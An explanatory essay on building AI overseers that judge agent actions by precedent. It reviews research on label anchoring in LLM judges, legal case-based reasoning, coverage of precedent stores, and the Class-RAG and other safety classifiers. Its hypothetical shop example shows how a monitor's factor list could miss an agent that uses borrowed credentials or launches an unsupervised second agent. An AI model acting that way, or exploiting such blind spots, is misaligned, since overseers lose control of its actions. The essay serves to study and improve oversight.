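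Examples that all have the same label can do more damage. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples with one label, then asked about items that belonged to the other category. Accuracy was 12% or lower in every model. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight examples had the same label, and 0% when all eight did. Overseers could face this problem, because retrieval by similarity will often return precedents that share a label. The six models were base models, though, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and Liu found a much smaller effect in one trained assistant when the prompt used its normal chat format.

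In 2023 tests, the largest models were the best at following reversed labels, but in the refund experiment they followed labels least. These results are compatible because the older tests measured whether a model could pick up a rule from examples, whereas Opus and Sol were given written criteria and told to apply them. Capable models can probably follow either rules or precedents, so the prompt should state which prevails.

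### Earlier verdicts as anchors

An overseer may also see decisions that nobody meant as precedents, such as an earlier verdict on the same action. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an invented earlier score, always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with this prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.7 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

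The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on real decisions about whether marketing messages broke a company's rules. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an older classifier's errors when it did not see the classifier's label and 11.3% when it did. When the researchers attached a wrong label to each message in a second set, GPT-4.1 switched to that label in 10.2% of the cases it had judged correctly without it. A warning to disregard earlier evaluations prevented the average loss of accuracy on the second set, but it did not reduce the shift when GPT-4.1 had to give a score. A second reviewer in a layered system should therefore not see the first one's verdict if its own is supposed to be independent.

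Verdicts on other cases have a weaker pull. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models give yes-or-no judgments after a conversation in which most earlier answers were "yes" or most were "no". The history moved the next answer by about five percentage points, and by roughly twice as much when the model was unsure. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, and a run of "no" had a larger effect than a run of "yes". The size of the effect is uncertain because Temkit discarded 7% of the responses as unreadable, and under the least favourable assumption about those, the effect nearly disappears. Whatever its size, starting a new conversation for each case avoids it.

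### Precedents that state a rule

Models appear to follow precedent more closely in experiments with legal materials. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges. In the appeal, a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes argued that the prosecution had to prove he specifically directed his help towards those crimes. Some versions of the file included a precedent that required such proof, and others included a precedent that did not. Each version also portrayed the defendant as either remorseful or defiant, a difference meant to be legally irrelevant.

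GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It upheld the conviction about 22 percentage points less often when the precedent favoured the defendant. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The human judges showed no significant response to the precedent, but were about 35 points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was defiant. With only 31 judges, the study could have missed a modest effect of precedent.

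In thirteen of fourteen reruns, which used other settings and newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro, the model again followed the precedent. In the other, GPT-4.1 leaned the opposite way. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) later gave GPT-5 a case that 61 federal judges had already decided, a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 made no errors.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran doubt that following precedent made GPT-4o the better judge. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so the judges were free to depart from it. GPT-4o also decided much as law students had, and few people think students are better at judging than professionals. Experienced judges can bend a rule that would produce a bad result. This objection is weaker for an automated overseer, because the shop's managers have not authorized it to depart from their decisions as a judge may, and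 they can change a bad precedent themselves.

In one side experiment, when the prompt told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, the effect of precedent disappeared, yet GPT-4o still mentioned precedent in 89% of its explanations. This is a problem for anyone who audits an overseer by reading its explanations, because a ruling that cites a precedent may not depend on it.

Each of these precedents was a reasoned decision on the exact legal point in dispute, while the refund precedents gave only a single word. This difference probably matters. AgentAuditor's accuracy also rose far more when its precedents included reasoning. Recorded reasons may therefore help a model use a precedent properly, but no version of the refund experiment seems to include them.

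How a system organises its legal material also matters. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) tested this with seven model configurations and 13 freedom-of-assembly cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models received passages from the court's guide to its case law, rather than labelled precedents, and had to predict whether the court would find a violation.

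| Material added to the facts of the case | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| An outline of the legal test | 75% (not significant) |
| Passages retrieved by similarity | 80% |
| Material retrieved from a map of legal concepts | 87% |
| Both kinds of material, side by side | 90% |
| Both, merged into a plan of the questions to answer | 96% |

Similar passages alone helped some models and harmed others. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 64% to 100%, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting fell from 85% to 54%, or from about eleven correct cases to seven. With the merged plan, GPT-5 got all 13 cases right. But GPT-5 wrote the plans for every model, so weaker models had help from a stronger one. Some of the models may also have seen the judgments in training. The exact percentages mean little with so few cases, but the experiment is another reason not to assume that similar text will help a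 capable model.

### Testing an overseer's use of precedent

The shop's managers could run the refund experiment on their own overseer. They would collect actions on which the overseer gives different verdicts when asked repeatedly, and write near-copies that any reviewer would clearly approve or block. Then they would show it the near-copies with correct labels, reversed labels and no labels. Yao and colleagues recommend repeating such tests whenever the model changes. For example, replacing Haiku with Opus would have lowered the label effect by about 34 points, although both are Claude models of the same generation.

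Whether a model passes depends on the managers' policy. If written rules take priority over precedents, reversing the precedents' labels should change very little. If precedents take priority, the verdict should follow the labels wherever the precedents settle the case, and an ordinary program can enforce that more reliably than an instruction in a prompt. Case law grounding does this by counting votes, and a program could also apply the result model's test. The language model would still have to describe the new case or judge which precedents are relevant. The managers would need to test that step too, because a misleading comparison could distort it before the program runs.

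## How many possible cases can a store of precedents cover?

A program can enforce precedents only in the cases they settle. If the precedents settle few of the cases that arise, most decisions go back to people or depend on the language model's own judgment.

### Coverage and reachability

Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, define the coverage of a stored case as the set of problems that a system can solve with it. The reachability of a problem is the set of stored cases that can provide its solution. Nobody can list all future problems, so Smyth and Keane treat the store itself as a sample of them. For a store *C*:

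Coverage(*c*) = {*c*′ ∈ *C* : Adaptable(*c*, *c*′)}

Reachable(*c*) = {*c*′ ∈ *C* : Adaptable(*c*′, *c*)}

Adaptable(*c*, *c*′) means that the system can solve *c*′ by adapting the solution of *c*. An overseer bound by precedent can reuse only a label, so the condition becomes that *c* determines the label that *c*′ must receive. Suppose the shop's store holds its two precedents and the approval of the new delivery times. Under the result model, Precedent 1 covers itself and that approval, which covers only itself.

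This estimate can't reveal a gap in the store, because every stored case covers at least itself. A store of only database actions would get a perfect score, even though it has no case about email. Smyth and Keane acknowledge that their method works less well when the store is a poor sample of future problems.

A stricter measure, taken from legal theory, is the share of all possible cases that the precedents settle. The shop's five factors make 2⁵ = 32 possible actions. Precedents 1 and 2 settle 6 of them under the result model and 12 under the reason model. If a reviewer then approves the new product descriptions because the change is reversible, the reason model settles 20. If the reviewer blocks them because of the credentials, the reason model settles 16.

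### Counting with 26 factors

CATO's 26 factors, 13 for each side, allow 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 possible cases. Take a precedent in which the winning side had three factors and the losing side two. Under the result model, the precedent covers a new case if the case has all three winning factors and no losing-side factors beyond those two. The new case may also have any of the other ten factors for the winning side. Under the reason model, if the judge gave a single factor as the reason, the new case needs only that one of the three winning factors.

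| | Result model | Reason model, one-factor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of the other winning factors | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 2¹² = 4,096 |
| Combinations of the losing factors | 2² = 4 | 2² = 4 |
| Cases the precedent settles | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Share of all possible cases | 0.006% | 0.024% |

Close decisions settle more. If one factor had been enough to win against five, the precedent would settle 131,072 cases under either model.

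A hundred precedents like the one in the table settle fewer than 409,600 cases (0.6% of the total) under the result model, because precedents for the same side always overlap. Each of them settles the case that has all 13 of that side's factors and none of the other's. Two such precedents with no factors in common share 128 cases. If they have two winning factors and one losing factor in common, they share 1,024, so together they settle 7,168 cases instead of 8,192.

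These percentages are also calculated as if every combination were equally likely, but some can't occur. A company can't have taken both some security measures and none, and it can't have restricted what outsiders did with a secret it never disclosed to them. These two constraints alone rule out seven-sixteenths of the combinations.

Real cases also have few factors. A random combination has 13 on average, but none of the trade secrets cases listed in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) has more than seven. Only 1.4% of all combinations have seven or fewer. Of those, the precedent in the table settles 0.08% under the result model and 0.67% under the reason model. These shares are still small, but they are 13 and 27 times the corresponding shares in the table.

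The distribution is even more uneven for an agent that does the same few jobs every day. A few precedents might be enough to judge most of the actions it takes, while covering only a tiny fraction of those it could take.

### Splitting cases into issues

Bench-Capon argues that the number of possible cases is so large because the theory compares whole cases. With 26 factors, a lawyer can nearly always find one that distinguishes the new case from a precedent. But courts decide a trade secrets dispute issue by issue. They ask, for example, whether the information was valuable and whether its owner kept it secret.

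In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, the court protected the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade because there was evidence of efforts to keep it secret, even though others could easily have duplicated it. Suppose a later defendant bribes an employee to get a secret that is just as easy to copy. *Mason* involved a breach of confidence and no bribe, so the case as a whole doesn't settle the new dispute, but it can still settle whether being easy to copy prevents the information from being a trade secret.

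Bench-Capon arranges the factors in a tree of 16 questions. Each question has at most five inputs, which are either factors or answers to questions lower in the tree, so it has at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Because each question has its own precedents, the combinations are added across questions rather than multiplied, for a total of 152. The two restrictions described above rule out five, leaving 147, and one case can help with several questions. Bench-Capon concludes that fewer than 150 precedents would settle everything, even under the result model, and notes that an earlier program, IBP, used more than 180 cases.

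The shop could do the same with its two concerns, permission and damage, by approving an action only if it passes on both. There are four combinations of factors for permission and eight for damage, so reviewers would have 12 combinations to settle instead of 32. Two of the earlier results would change:

- **Product descriptions:** the overseer must now block this change. Precedent 2 established that a request doesn't make up for borrowed credentials, and reversibility has no bearing on permission.
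- **Category names:** this change becomes unsettled, because neither precedent shows whether the agent has permission when nobody asked for the change.

The second result should please the managers, who were uneasy about having to approve that change. The first shows that the method assumes strength on one issue never compensates for weakness on another. If customer data were leaking and the agent could stop it with a reversible change, the managers might well forgive the agent for using a borrowed password. Bench-Capon recognises that some considerations trade off against each other, as when a more serious suspected crime justifies a greater intrusion on privacy. He would add a combined factor for each trade-off, as the shop would for altered tests.

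The method also requires knowing how each issue came out. An approval shows that the action passed on both issues, but a "block" without a reason doesn't show which one it failed.

A set of 150 precedents is enough only if it includes the rare combinations. A combination that occurs in one case in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing among the first thousand cases. Bench-Capon's tree assumes that enough precedents exist for every question. The shop has an advantage over a court here, because its managers can make up the missing cases and ask reviewers to decide them.

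Finally, the count is based on the assumptions that each factor is either present or absent and that past decisions are correct and still valid. Bench-Capon points out that several considerations in trade secrets law are matters of degree, that the law changes, and that any collection of precedents probably contains biased or mistaken decisions. The figure of 150 is therefore a best case for a mature and stable field.

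### Consistency and landmarks in datasets

In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested how well the theory fits data by treating every example in several machine-learning datasets as a precedent under the result model with dimensions. They used logistic regression to determine which direction of each dimension favoured which outcome.

They call a case inconsistent if another precedent requires the opposite label, and a store complete if it settles every possible case. A landmark is a stored case whose label the rest of the store doesn't already require. The landmarks alone settle every case that the whole store settles, because if one precedent requires the label of a second, it also requires every label that the second requires. In the shop, both original precedents are landmarks, but the approval of the delivery times isn't, since Precedent 1 already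 required it.

In this table, the last column is calculated from the number of landmarks.

| Dataset | Cases | Landmarks | Consistent | Cases whose label the others require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a phone company | 7,010 | 6,009 | 95.6% | 14% |
| University admission | 500 | 90 | 91.2% | 82% |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 23 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% | 98% |
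| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | 462 | 48.5% | 99.5% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% | 98.5% |
| COMPAS, relabelled by a rule | 907 | 6 | 100% | 99% |

Coverage means little when precedents conflict, as they do in the COMPAS data. For nearly every defendant, the other cases require the correct label, but for most defendants they also require the opposite one. Two outliers cause much of this conflict. One is a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. His case requires the label "did not reoffend" for anyone with a better record on every dimension, which applies to 4,036 cases. The other is a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend, and her case requires the label "reoffended" for about 5,000 cases.

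Reoffending isn't a decision, but judging someone's risk of it is, and could follow precedent. So van Woerkom and colleagues kept only each person's age and number of earlier offences, and relabelled the cases with a simple rule for predicting reoffending. The inconsistency disappeared. After they capped age at "100 or over" and added one case, five landmarks settled every possible case:

| Age | Earlier offences | Risk |
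|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | high |
| 21 | 1 | low |
| 23 | 2 | high |
| 24 | 3 | low |
| 100 or over | 4 | high |

An overseer's store could have outliers too. If a reviewer approves a very dangerous action by mistake, that precedent requires the overseer to approve every action that is less dangerous on every dimension. The worst labelling mistakes would therefore cover the most cases. But these mistakes would usually be landmarks, and people can check a few dozen landmarks by hand.

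The phone company's customers have the opposite problem. Their labels are consistent largely because the cases seldom bear on one another. When van Woerkom and colleagues chose the directions of the dimensions by simple correlation instead of logistic regression, the number of landmarks fell from 6,009 to 1,259, so the other cases required the right label for 82% of customers instead of 14%. But consistency fell to 59.2%. They take the higher consistency under logistic regression as a sign that it is the better method. Someone building an overseer would also have to consider how many cases each method leaves unsettled.

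The welfare data fit badly for a different reason. The benefit helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. Living far away counts against a claim if the spouse is an in-patient but in favour of it if the spouse is an out-patient, so distance has no fixed direction. The researchers removed distance and two other features with no fixed direction, then relabelled the cases to match. The new dataset was fully consistent.

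They also completed this store automatically. They used Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, to search for a possible case that no precedent settled. The procedure labeled that case using the known rule for the benefit, added it to the store, and searched again. It ended with a complete, consistent store of 19 landmarks. The shop could use the same procedure with a reviewer in place of the rule, though the search may never end if a dimension has no upper limit.

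The theory therefore suits data in which each feature always favours the same outcome and the labels come from decisions that respect earlier ones. None of these datasets clearly records real decisions by people. Most are at least partly synthetic, and COMPAS records what defendants did. It is still unknown how consistent a store of human approvals would be.

### What if some facts are missing?

So far, every case has had a complete list of factors, but an agent's log may not show whether anyone tested a command. A thesis with the same title as the article, van Woerkom (2025), *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, extends the result model to factors whose presence is unknown. A precedent with decision *s* requires the same decision in a new case if two conditions hold:

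1. Every factor for *s* that was known to be present in the precedent is also known to be present in the new case.
2. Every factor against *s* that was known to be absent in the precedent is also known to be absent in the new case.

Van Woerkom proves that this is the same as filling the gaps in both cases by treating unknown factors for *s* as absent and unknown factors against *s* as present.

That is cautious for the new case. If the log doesn't show whose credentials the agent will use, Precedent 1 can't require approval, because the agent used its own credentials in that case, so the overseer should find out. Once the known facts settle a case, further facts can't change the decision, so the overseer can stop looking as soon as the precedents require one.

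Filling a precedent's gaps in this way lets it decide more cases. Suppose nobody had recorded whose credentials the agent used to deactivate the discount codes. The model would treat Precedent 1 as an approval given despite borrowed credentials, so the overseer would have to approve the new product descriptions. Van Woerkom justifies this on the grounds that the known facts were enough for the original decision. That makes sense if the reviewer didn't know whose credentials were used, but the inference is wrong if the reviewer knew and the record merely omits it. A store should therefore distinguish facts the reviewer didn't know from facts that weren't recorded.

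Two precedents can also conflict over a case that isn't in the store. Suppose the only factors in one record are that a reviewer approved a reversible change to live data, and the only factors in another are that a reviewer blocked a requested action with borrowed credentials. These records don't contradict each other, but the change to the product descriptions has all four factors, so the two precedents require opposite decisions about it. Van Woerkom calls this an "inconsistency waiting to happen". A search through possible cases will find it, even though comparing the stored cases with each other won't.

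The thesis also shows that a store using the result model can get the effect of the reason model by leaving out of each record any factors that favored the winning side but were not part of the reason. This is convenient for programming, but an auditor would still want the full record.

### Estimating coverage

A computer can check all 67 million combinations of 26 factors. It can't do this for cases described in ordinary text or for dimensions with unlimited values. *How Many Cases Do You Need?* (Leake and Wilson, 2011) compares ways to estimate coverage from a limited number of tests. One is leave-one-out testing, which removes a stored case and checks whether the others give the right answer for it. Another is a Monte Carlo method, which generates random problems and counts how many have a sufficiently similar case in the store. This method doesn't need the correct answers, so it can test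 problems that nobody has decided.

They tried both methods on four datasets, for recognising advertisements, classifying particles, predicting income levels and rating cars. Both estimates followed real accuracy closely on the advertisement and particle datasets. On the income and car datasets, leave-one-out testing with the whole store did better than the Monte Carlo method. A third measure, which treats the store as a sample of future problems, as Smyth and Keane do, kept rising almost in a straight line as the store grew, even after accuracy had levelled off.

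Leake and Wilson also predicted how many cases a store would need. They fitted this curve to the estimates, where *x* is the number of cases, *c* is the highest coverage the store can approach, and *b* and *p* set the shape:

*f*(*x*) = *c* · (1 − (*x* + *b*)⁻ᵖ)

Predictions become possible once growth starts to slow. With 120 cases in the store, the researchers predicted the size needed to come within 5% of the best accuracy. Measured against the largest store in the experiment, the Monte Carlo predictions were off by 2% to 18%, and those from full leave-one-out testing by 13% to 27%. The Monte Carlo method used only 50 random problems. When leave-one-out testing was also limited to 50 problems, it gave no prediction for two datasets and was off by 1,038% on a third.

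Fifty problems give only a rough estimate of coverage. If the true figure is 80%, the estimate will typically be off by about six percentage points. Generating more problems takes only computing time, but choosing which ones to generate is harder. A uniform sample of all combinations includes many that never occur. Leake and Wilson suggest sampling problems according to how often they are likely to occur and giving more weight to serious failures, but they did not test either idea. Leake and a different Wilson had already warned in *Remembering Why to Remember* (2000) that coverage can be a poor guide to performance when problems are unevenly distributed.

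The shop could sample actions from its recent logs to estimate how often new actions will be settled, and use the full list of combinations to look for gaps. But both measures depend on the list of factors. The message to four thousand customers was not requested, tested or reversible, and it didn't touch live data or use borrowed credentials, so none of the five factors applies to it. If a reviewer had once approved an unrequested delivery update to a single customer, that case would have no factors either. The mass mailing would then count as settled under both models, and the overseer would have to approve it.

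## What goes wrong when the behaviour is new?

The shop's overseer would have to approve a mailing to four thousand customers because none of its five factors describes reaching people outside the company. A missing factor is one of four ways in which new behaviour can defeat oversight by precedent. Each of these actions illustrates a different one:

- No precedent is close. The user asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice from the shop's bank account. The bank can't reverse the payment, and every stored case concerns the database.
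- The closest precedent is misleading. The user asks the agent to deactivate last month's discount codes. The agent proposes the same command as in Precedent 1, but with the backup job's password.
- The deciding feature is missing from the overseer's vocabulary. The agent proposes to deactivate the codes with its own password, but its script also starts a second agent that nobody supervises.
- The human standard has changed. The agent proposes exactly what the reviewer approved in Precedent 1, but the managers have since forbidden untested commands on live data.

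An overseer could copy the label of the most similar precedent, or it could apply the reason model.

| New action | Copying the closest label | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the invoice | the label of whichever database case is closest | unsettled |
| Codes, with a borrowed password | approve | unsettled |
| Codes, with a second agent | approve | must approve |
| Codes, untested, after the ban | approve | must approve |

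The invoice has only one of the listed factors, "requested", and neither precedent gives that as its reason. The action with the borrowed password has the same factors as the new product descriptions, a case the two precedents also left unsettled. An overseer that escalates unsettled cases would therefore ask a person about the invoice and the password, but approve the other two actions without asking.

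### Why retrieval always returns something

A retrieval program only ranks the stored cases by their distance from the new case, so unless the store is empty, it returns the nearest one, however distant. The legal models instead test each precedent against a fixed condition. If every precedent fails, the new case is unsettled.

A developer can set a maximum distance for retrieval, although it is hard to find one that separates unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. Class-RAG, which Meta built to screen prompts for harmful content, had no such limit. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, describe its four parts:

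1. An embedding model computes each prompt's embedding.
2. A library holds 7,050 examples, 3,484 of them safe and 3,566 unsafe. Each has a label, an embedding and a short explanation written by a language model.
3. A retrieval module finds the two closest safe examples and the two closest unsafe ones.
4. A version of Llama-3-8B, trained for this task, reads the new prompt with the four examples and estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe.

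With these settings, the retrieval module supplies four examples for every prompt. One prompt reproduced in the paper describes a clock tower behind a building and has stray spaces inside its words. For this prompt, the module retrieved examples about an old man telling stories, another old man with a cane, a dancer at a festival and a giggling child. The storytelling example is labelled "unsafe", and its stored explanation is an error message.

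### Class-RAG on unfamiliar prompts

Chen and colleagues built the library from CoPro, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that also supplied the training data. The system scored a perfect 1.000 on CoPro's test prompts, even on a set labelled as out of distribution. They then tested it on I2P++, which mixes unsafe prompts from an outside dataset with image captions they assumed were safe.

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the system flags. Lowering the cut-off probability for flagging a prompt raises recall but usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off. The area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier and about equal to the share of unsafe prompts in the test for a classifier that guesses.

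With only the CoPro library, Class-RAG scored 0.229 on I2P++. The researchers then added up to 1,691 outside examples to the library without retraining the model. They also tested a second outside dataset, UD, which is more similar to CoPro.

| Outside examples added | Score on I2P++ | Score on UD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.966 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.973 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.977 |
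| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.985 |

The first 212 examples produced more than half of the total gain on I2P++, which is an advantage of precedents. Chen and colleagues estimate that a change to the library takes effect within minutes or hours, while retraining a classifier takes days or weeks.

But the gain measures how well the system handles a new kind of prompt after people have labelled examples of it. The added examples came from the validation splits of I2P++ and UD, the same datasets that supplied the test prompts, so they closely resembled those prompts. I2P++ may also have been unusually easy to learn, because its safe and unsafe prompts came from different sources. A model could do well by recognising the style of an image caption, without judging harm.

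The 0.229 is more informative about new behaviour, particularly next to the 0.377 the model scored on I2P++ when Chen and colleagues gave it no examples. The model also did better without examples on UD, scoring 0.959 against 0.917. The closest available precedents were therefore worse than none. DeepSeek's refund decisions were similarly shifted by precedents written for a different request, even though the precedents' labels had little effect.

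Both results come from a small model that had learned to rely on retrieved examples. A more capable model might ignore the dancer and the giggling child. Class-RAG's developers could change the number of examples, but the system could not leave out distant ones for a particular prompt, which an overseer for agents should be able to do.

### When the closest precedent misleads

Class-RAG's library also contains two nearly identical sentences about a surgeon with a scalpel. One is labelled "unsafe" because it might encourage self-harm, and the other "safe" because it describes surgery neutrally. A new sentence about a surgeon will be close to both, and whether it calls the surgeon's hand "steady" or "confident" may determine which is closer.

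Trained classifiers can make the same kind of mistake when a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tested their classifier on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The choice of training dataset affected the error rate more than the size of the model did. The version with 86 million parameters wrongly flagged 40% of the prompts after training on AEGIS2.0 and 5.6% after training on WildGuardMix. A version more than three times as large wrongly flagged 22% and 1.6%, respectively.

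*HoloAegis* (2026) examines classifiers that judge prompts by their position among embeddings, without training for the task. They matched seven-billion-parameter language models at detecting toxicity and did better on harms that cluster together, but did worse on judgments that depend on context. Whether an agent may use a particular password is such a judgment, because it depends on why someone issued it.

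### A feature that nobody listed

The script that starts a second agent is harder to catch. It sets each expired code to inactive, as in Precedent 1. It then launches another agent with instructions to look for expired codes every night and deal with them. That agent's actions don't pass through the overseer. The language model that describes cases for the overseer fills in the five factors:

| | Precedent 1 | New action |
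|---|---|---|
| Requested by the user | yes | yes |
| Reversible | yes | yes |
| Tested | no | no |
| Touches live data | yes | yes |
| Uses credentials issued for another task | no | no |

The two columns are identical, so the new case is exactly as strong as Precedent 1, and the overseer must approve it even under the result model, the more cautious of the two models. That model's verdicts are safe to follow without further checks only if the description of the case includes everything that matters.

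A court would name the difference. Once someone adds "starts an unsupervised agent" as a factor for blocking, the new action (*Y*) has an opposing factor that Precedent 1 (*X*) lacks:

*Y*(block) = {live data, starts an unsupervised agent}

*X*(block) = {live data}

The first set is no longer contained in the second, so Precedent 1 doesn't require approval under either model. A reviewer can block the script because of the second agent without contradicting the earlier decision, since the reviewer of Precedent 1 never had to weigh that factor. Blocking it ranks the unsupervised agent above "requested" and "reversible" together. From then on, the overseer must block any similar script unless it has a further factor in its favour, such as a test.

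Someone also has to record whether the new factor was present in each old case. Under van Woerkom's extension of the result model to missing facts, an opposing factor counts as present in a precedent if nobody recorded it. If the new factor is left blank in Precedent 1, that case counts as approval of an unsupervised agent, and the overseer must approve the script after all.

In court, the losing side's lawyer has a strong motive to find such a difference. Nobody has that role when the shop's overseer decides a case, and its form has no box for a second agent. A language model that reads the whole script might still notice the launch command, but a model that can only tick the form's five boxes cannot report it.

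Adding a "none of these" option may not be enough. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed half of the categories from several lists of harms and tested whether models could recognise when the right category for unsafe content was missing. On three collections of text, GPT-4o-mini had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100) between 32 and 36, and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 17 and 32. The researchers found that these models tended to force unsafe prompts into the remaining categories.

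ProGuard, a model trained for the task, scored between 57 and 68, but if half of the cases belonged to removed categories, a model that always answered "not on the list" would score 67. Both general models were small, and newer models have since overtaken them, so current overseers may do better. The shop's managers should still test their overseer by deleting a factor from the list and checking whether it reports that something is missing.

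### When people change their minds

A limit on distance can't catch the command that the managers have banned, because its distance from Precedent 1 is zero. Adding a new precedent doesn't solve the problem either if the old one stays. If a reviewer blocks an untested deactivation of discount codes because of the live data, the new decision contradicts Precedent 1. A retrieval program would return both cases, and the overseer couldn't tell which one reflects the current standard.

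The managers can relabel or withdraw the old precedents, but relabelling works only if the overseer follows the new labels. Chen and colleagues tested this by reversing every label in Class-RAG's library and removing the explanations. Class-RAG switched its answer from "safe" to "unsafe" for 99.5% of the prompts that were actually safe, but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 12.3% of the unsafe ones.

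Chen and colleagues interpret this as a strong ability to follow the examples, though a weaker one for safe examples, which they attribute to Llama 3's safety training. But by their count, the model called about 93% of all prompts unsafe with the reversed library. It may have responded to the conflict between labels and content mostly by choosing the cautious answer, and only sometimes by adopting the new standard.

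Managers who tighten a rule could probably rely on such an overseer, but if they relax one, it might keep blocking what they now allow. Newer models differ widely in how far they follow labels, as the refund experiment showed, so whenever managers change a policy, they would need to check both that the overseer blocks what is newly banned and that it allows what is newly permitted.

### How much are old precedents worth?

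Statistical theory describes more exactly how old labels become less useful. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, study a classifier that labels a new case by majority vote among the closest labelled cases. They assume that the mix of cases has changed but the standard for labelling them has not.

Their main quantity is the transfer exponent, *γ*. Draw a ball of radius *r* around a new case. Let *P*(*B*) be the probability that an old case falls inside it, and *Q*(*B*) the probability that a new case does. Then *γ* is the smallest number for which every such ball satisfies

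*P*(*B*) ≥ *C* · *Q*(*B*) · (*r*/Δ)^*γ*

where Δ is the greatest distance between any two possible cases and *C* is a positive constant. If *γ* is 0, old cases are reasonably common wherever new ones occur. A larger *γ* means that old cases can become scarce more quickly as the ball shrinks, so a new case may have few close precedents. If *γ* is infinite, old cases may be entirely absent around some of the new ones.

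Suppose the store holds *n*ₒ labels on old cases and *n*ₙ labels on new ones. In the worst case, the classifier's error, beyond the error that no classifier can avoid, shrinks in proportion to

(*n*ₒ^(*d*₀/(*d*₀ + *γ*/*α*)) + *n*ₙ)^(−(*β* + 1)/*d*₀)

Here *α* measures how smoothly the right answer changes from one case to the next, and *β* is larger when fewer cases are close calls. In the simpler of the two settings, *d*₀ is 2 + *d*/*α*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in which new cases vary.

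The sum inside the outer brackets works as an exchange rate between old and new labels. With *d* = 2 and *α* = 1, *d*₀ is 4. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 old labels are then worth this many new ones:

| Transfer exponent *γ* | Value of 10,000 old labels, in new labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | about 1,600 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 12 | 10 |
| infinite | 1 |

At *γ* = 4, a few hundred new cases labelled by a reviewer contribute more than the ten thousand old labels. Kpotufe and Martinet also prove that no other method, even one given the exact frequency of each kind of case, can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Unlabelled logs of new actions therefore can't replace people's decisions.

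They also adapt a procedure for choosing which new cases people should label. In outline, it finds the 2*k* cases closest to each new case and requests a label for the new case if fewer than *k* of them are labelled. This directs people's time to cases with few precedents nearby.

The exponent is infinite when new cases vary in a dimension in which the old ones never did. This is the second agent's situation if the overseer's description includes that dimension. If it doesn't, the theory's main assumption fails. The script and Precedent 1 are identical in the five-factor description, yet people want different answers for them. The overseer can't distinguish a missing factor from a change in the human standard. Kpotufe and Martinet note that when the standards for old and new cases differ, their guarantee gains an error term for the difference, which more old precedents won't remove.

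The theory also assumes that very similar cases usually deserve the same answer. The two deletion commands with different passwords violate this assumption if we measure similarity by the distance between embeddings.

### Tests on harms left out of training

A nearest-neighbour classifier learns only from its labelled cases, but a language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about what people consider harmful, so it may recognise a harm that nobody labelled. Researchers test this by removing a known kind of harm from a classifier's training data.

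Islam and Surdeanu left four randomly chosen topics out of the training data for their classifier and measured its F1 on prompts about each one.

| Topic | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and other illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Scores for three topics barely changed, probably because the training data still included similar topics, such as a separate one on harm caused by spreading misinformation. No remaining topic was obviously similar to copyright. Islam and Surdeanu call its score of 62.2 reasonable for an unseen topic, but if every test prompt about copyright was unsafe, the classifier caught about 45% of them, down from 77%.

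Telling a model about a new category can help. In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to reason about a list of harm categories before giving a verdict. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark held out of training, the model scored an F1 of 77.2 when given its usual list and 82.3 when given the benchmark's own categories. Some of those categories probably overlapped with the usual list, so this is a modest test of how the model handles new ones.

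ShieldGemma, an older classifier from Google, scored 48.2 on the same benchmark. Its four categories are dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. In another benchmark, someone asks how to move secretly into an abandoned ski lodge to avoid rent. None of the four categories covers this request, and ShieldGemma did not flag it. RSafe can accept a new category at any time, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that its users must be able to name it. The shop's managers could have named unsupervised agents as a category only if they had thought of them.

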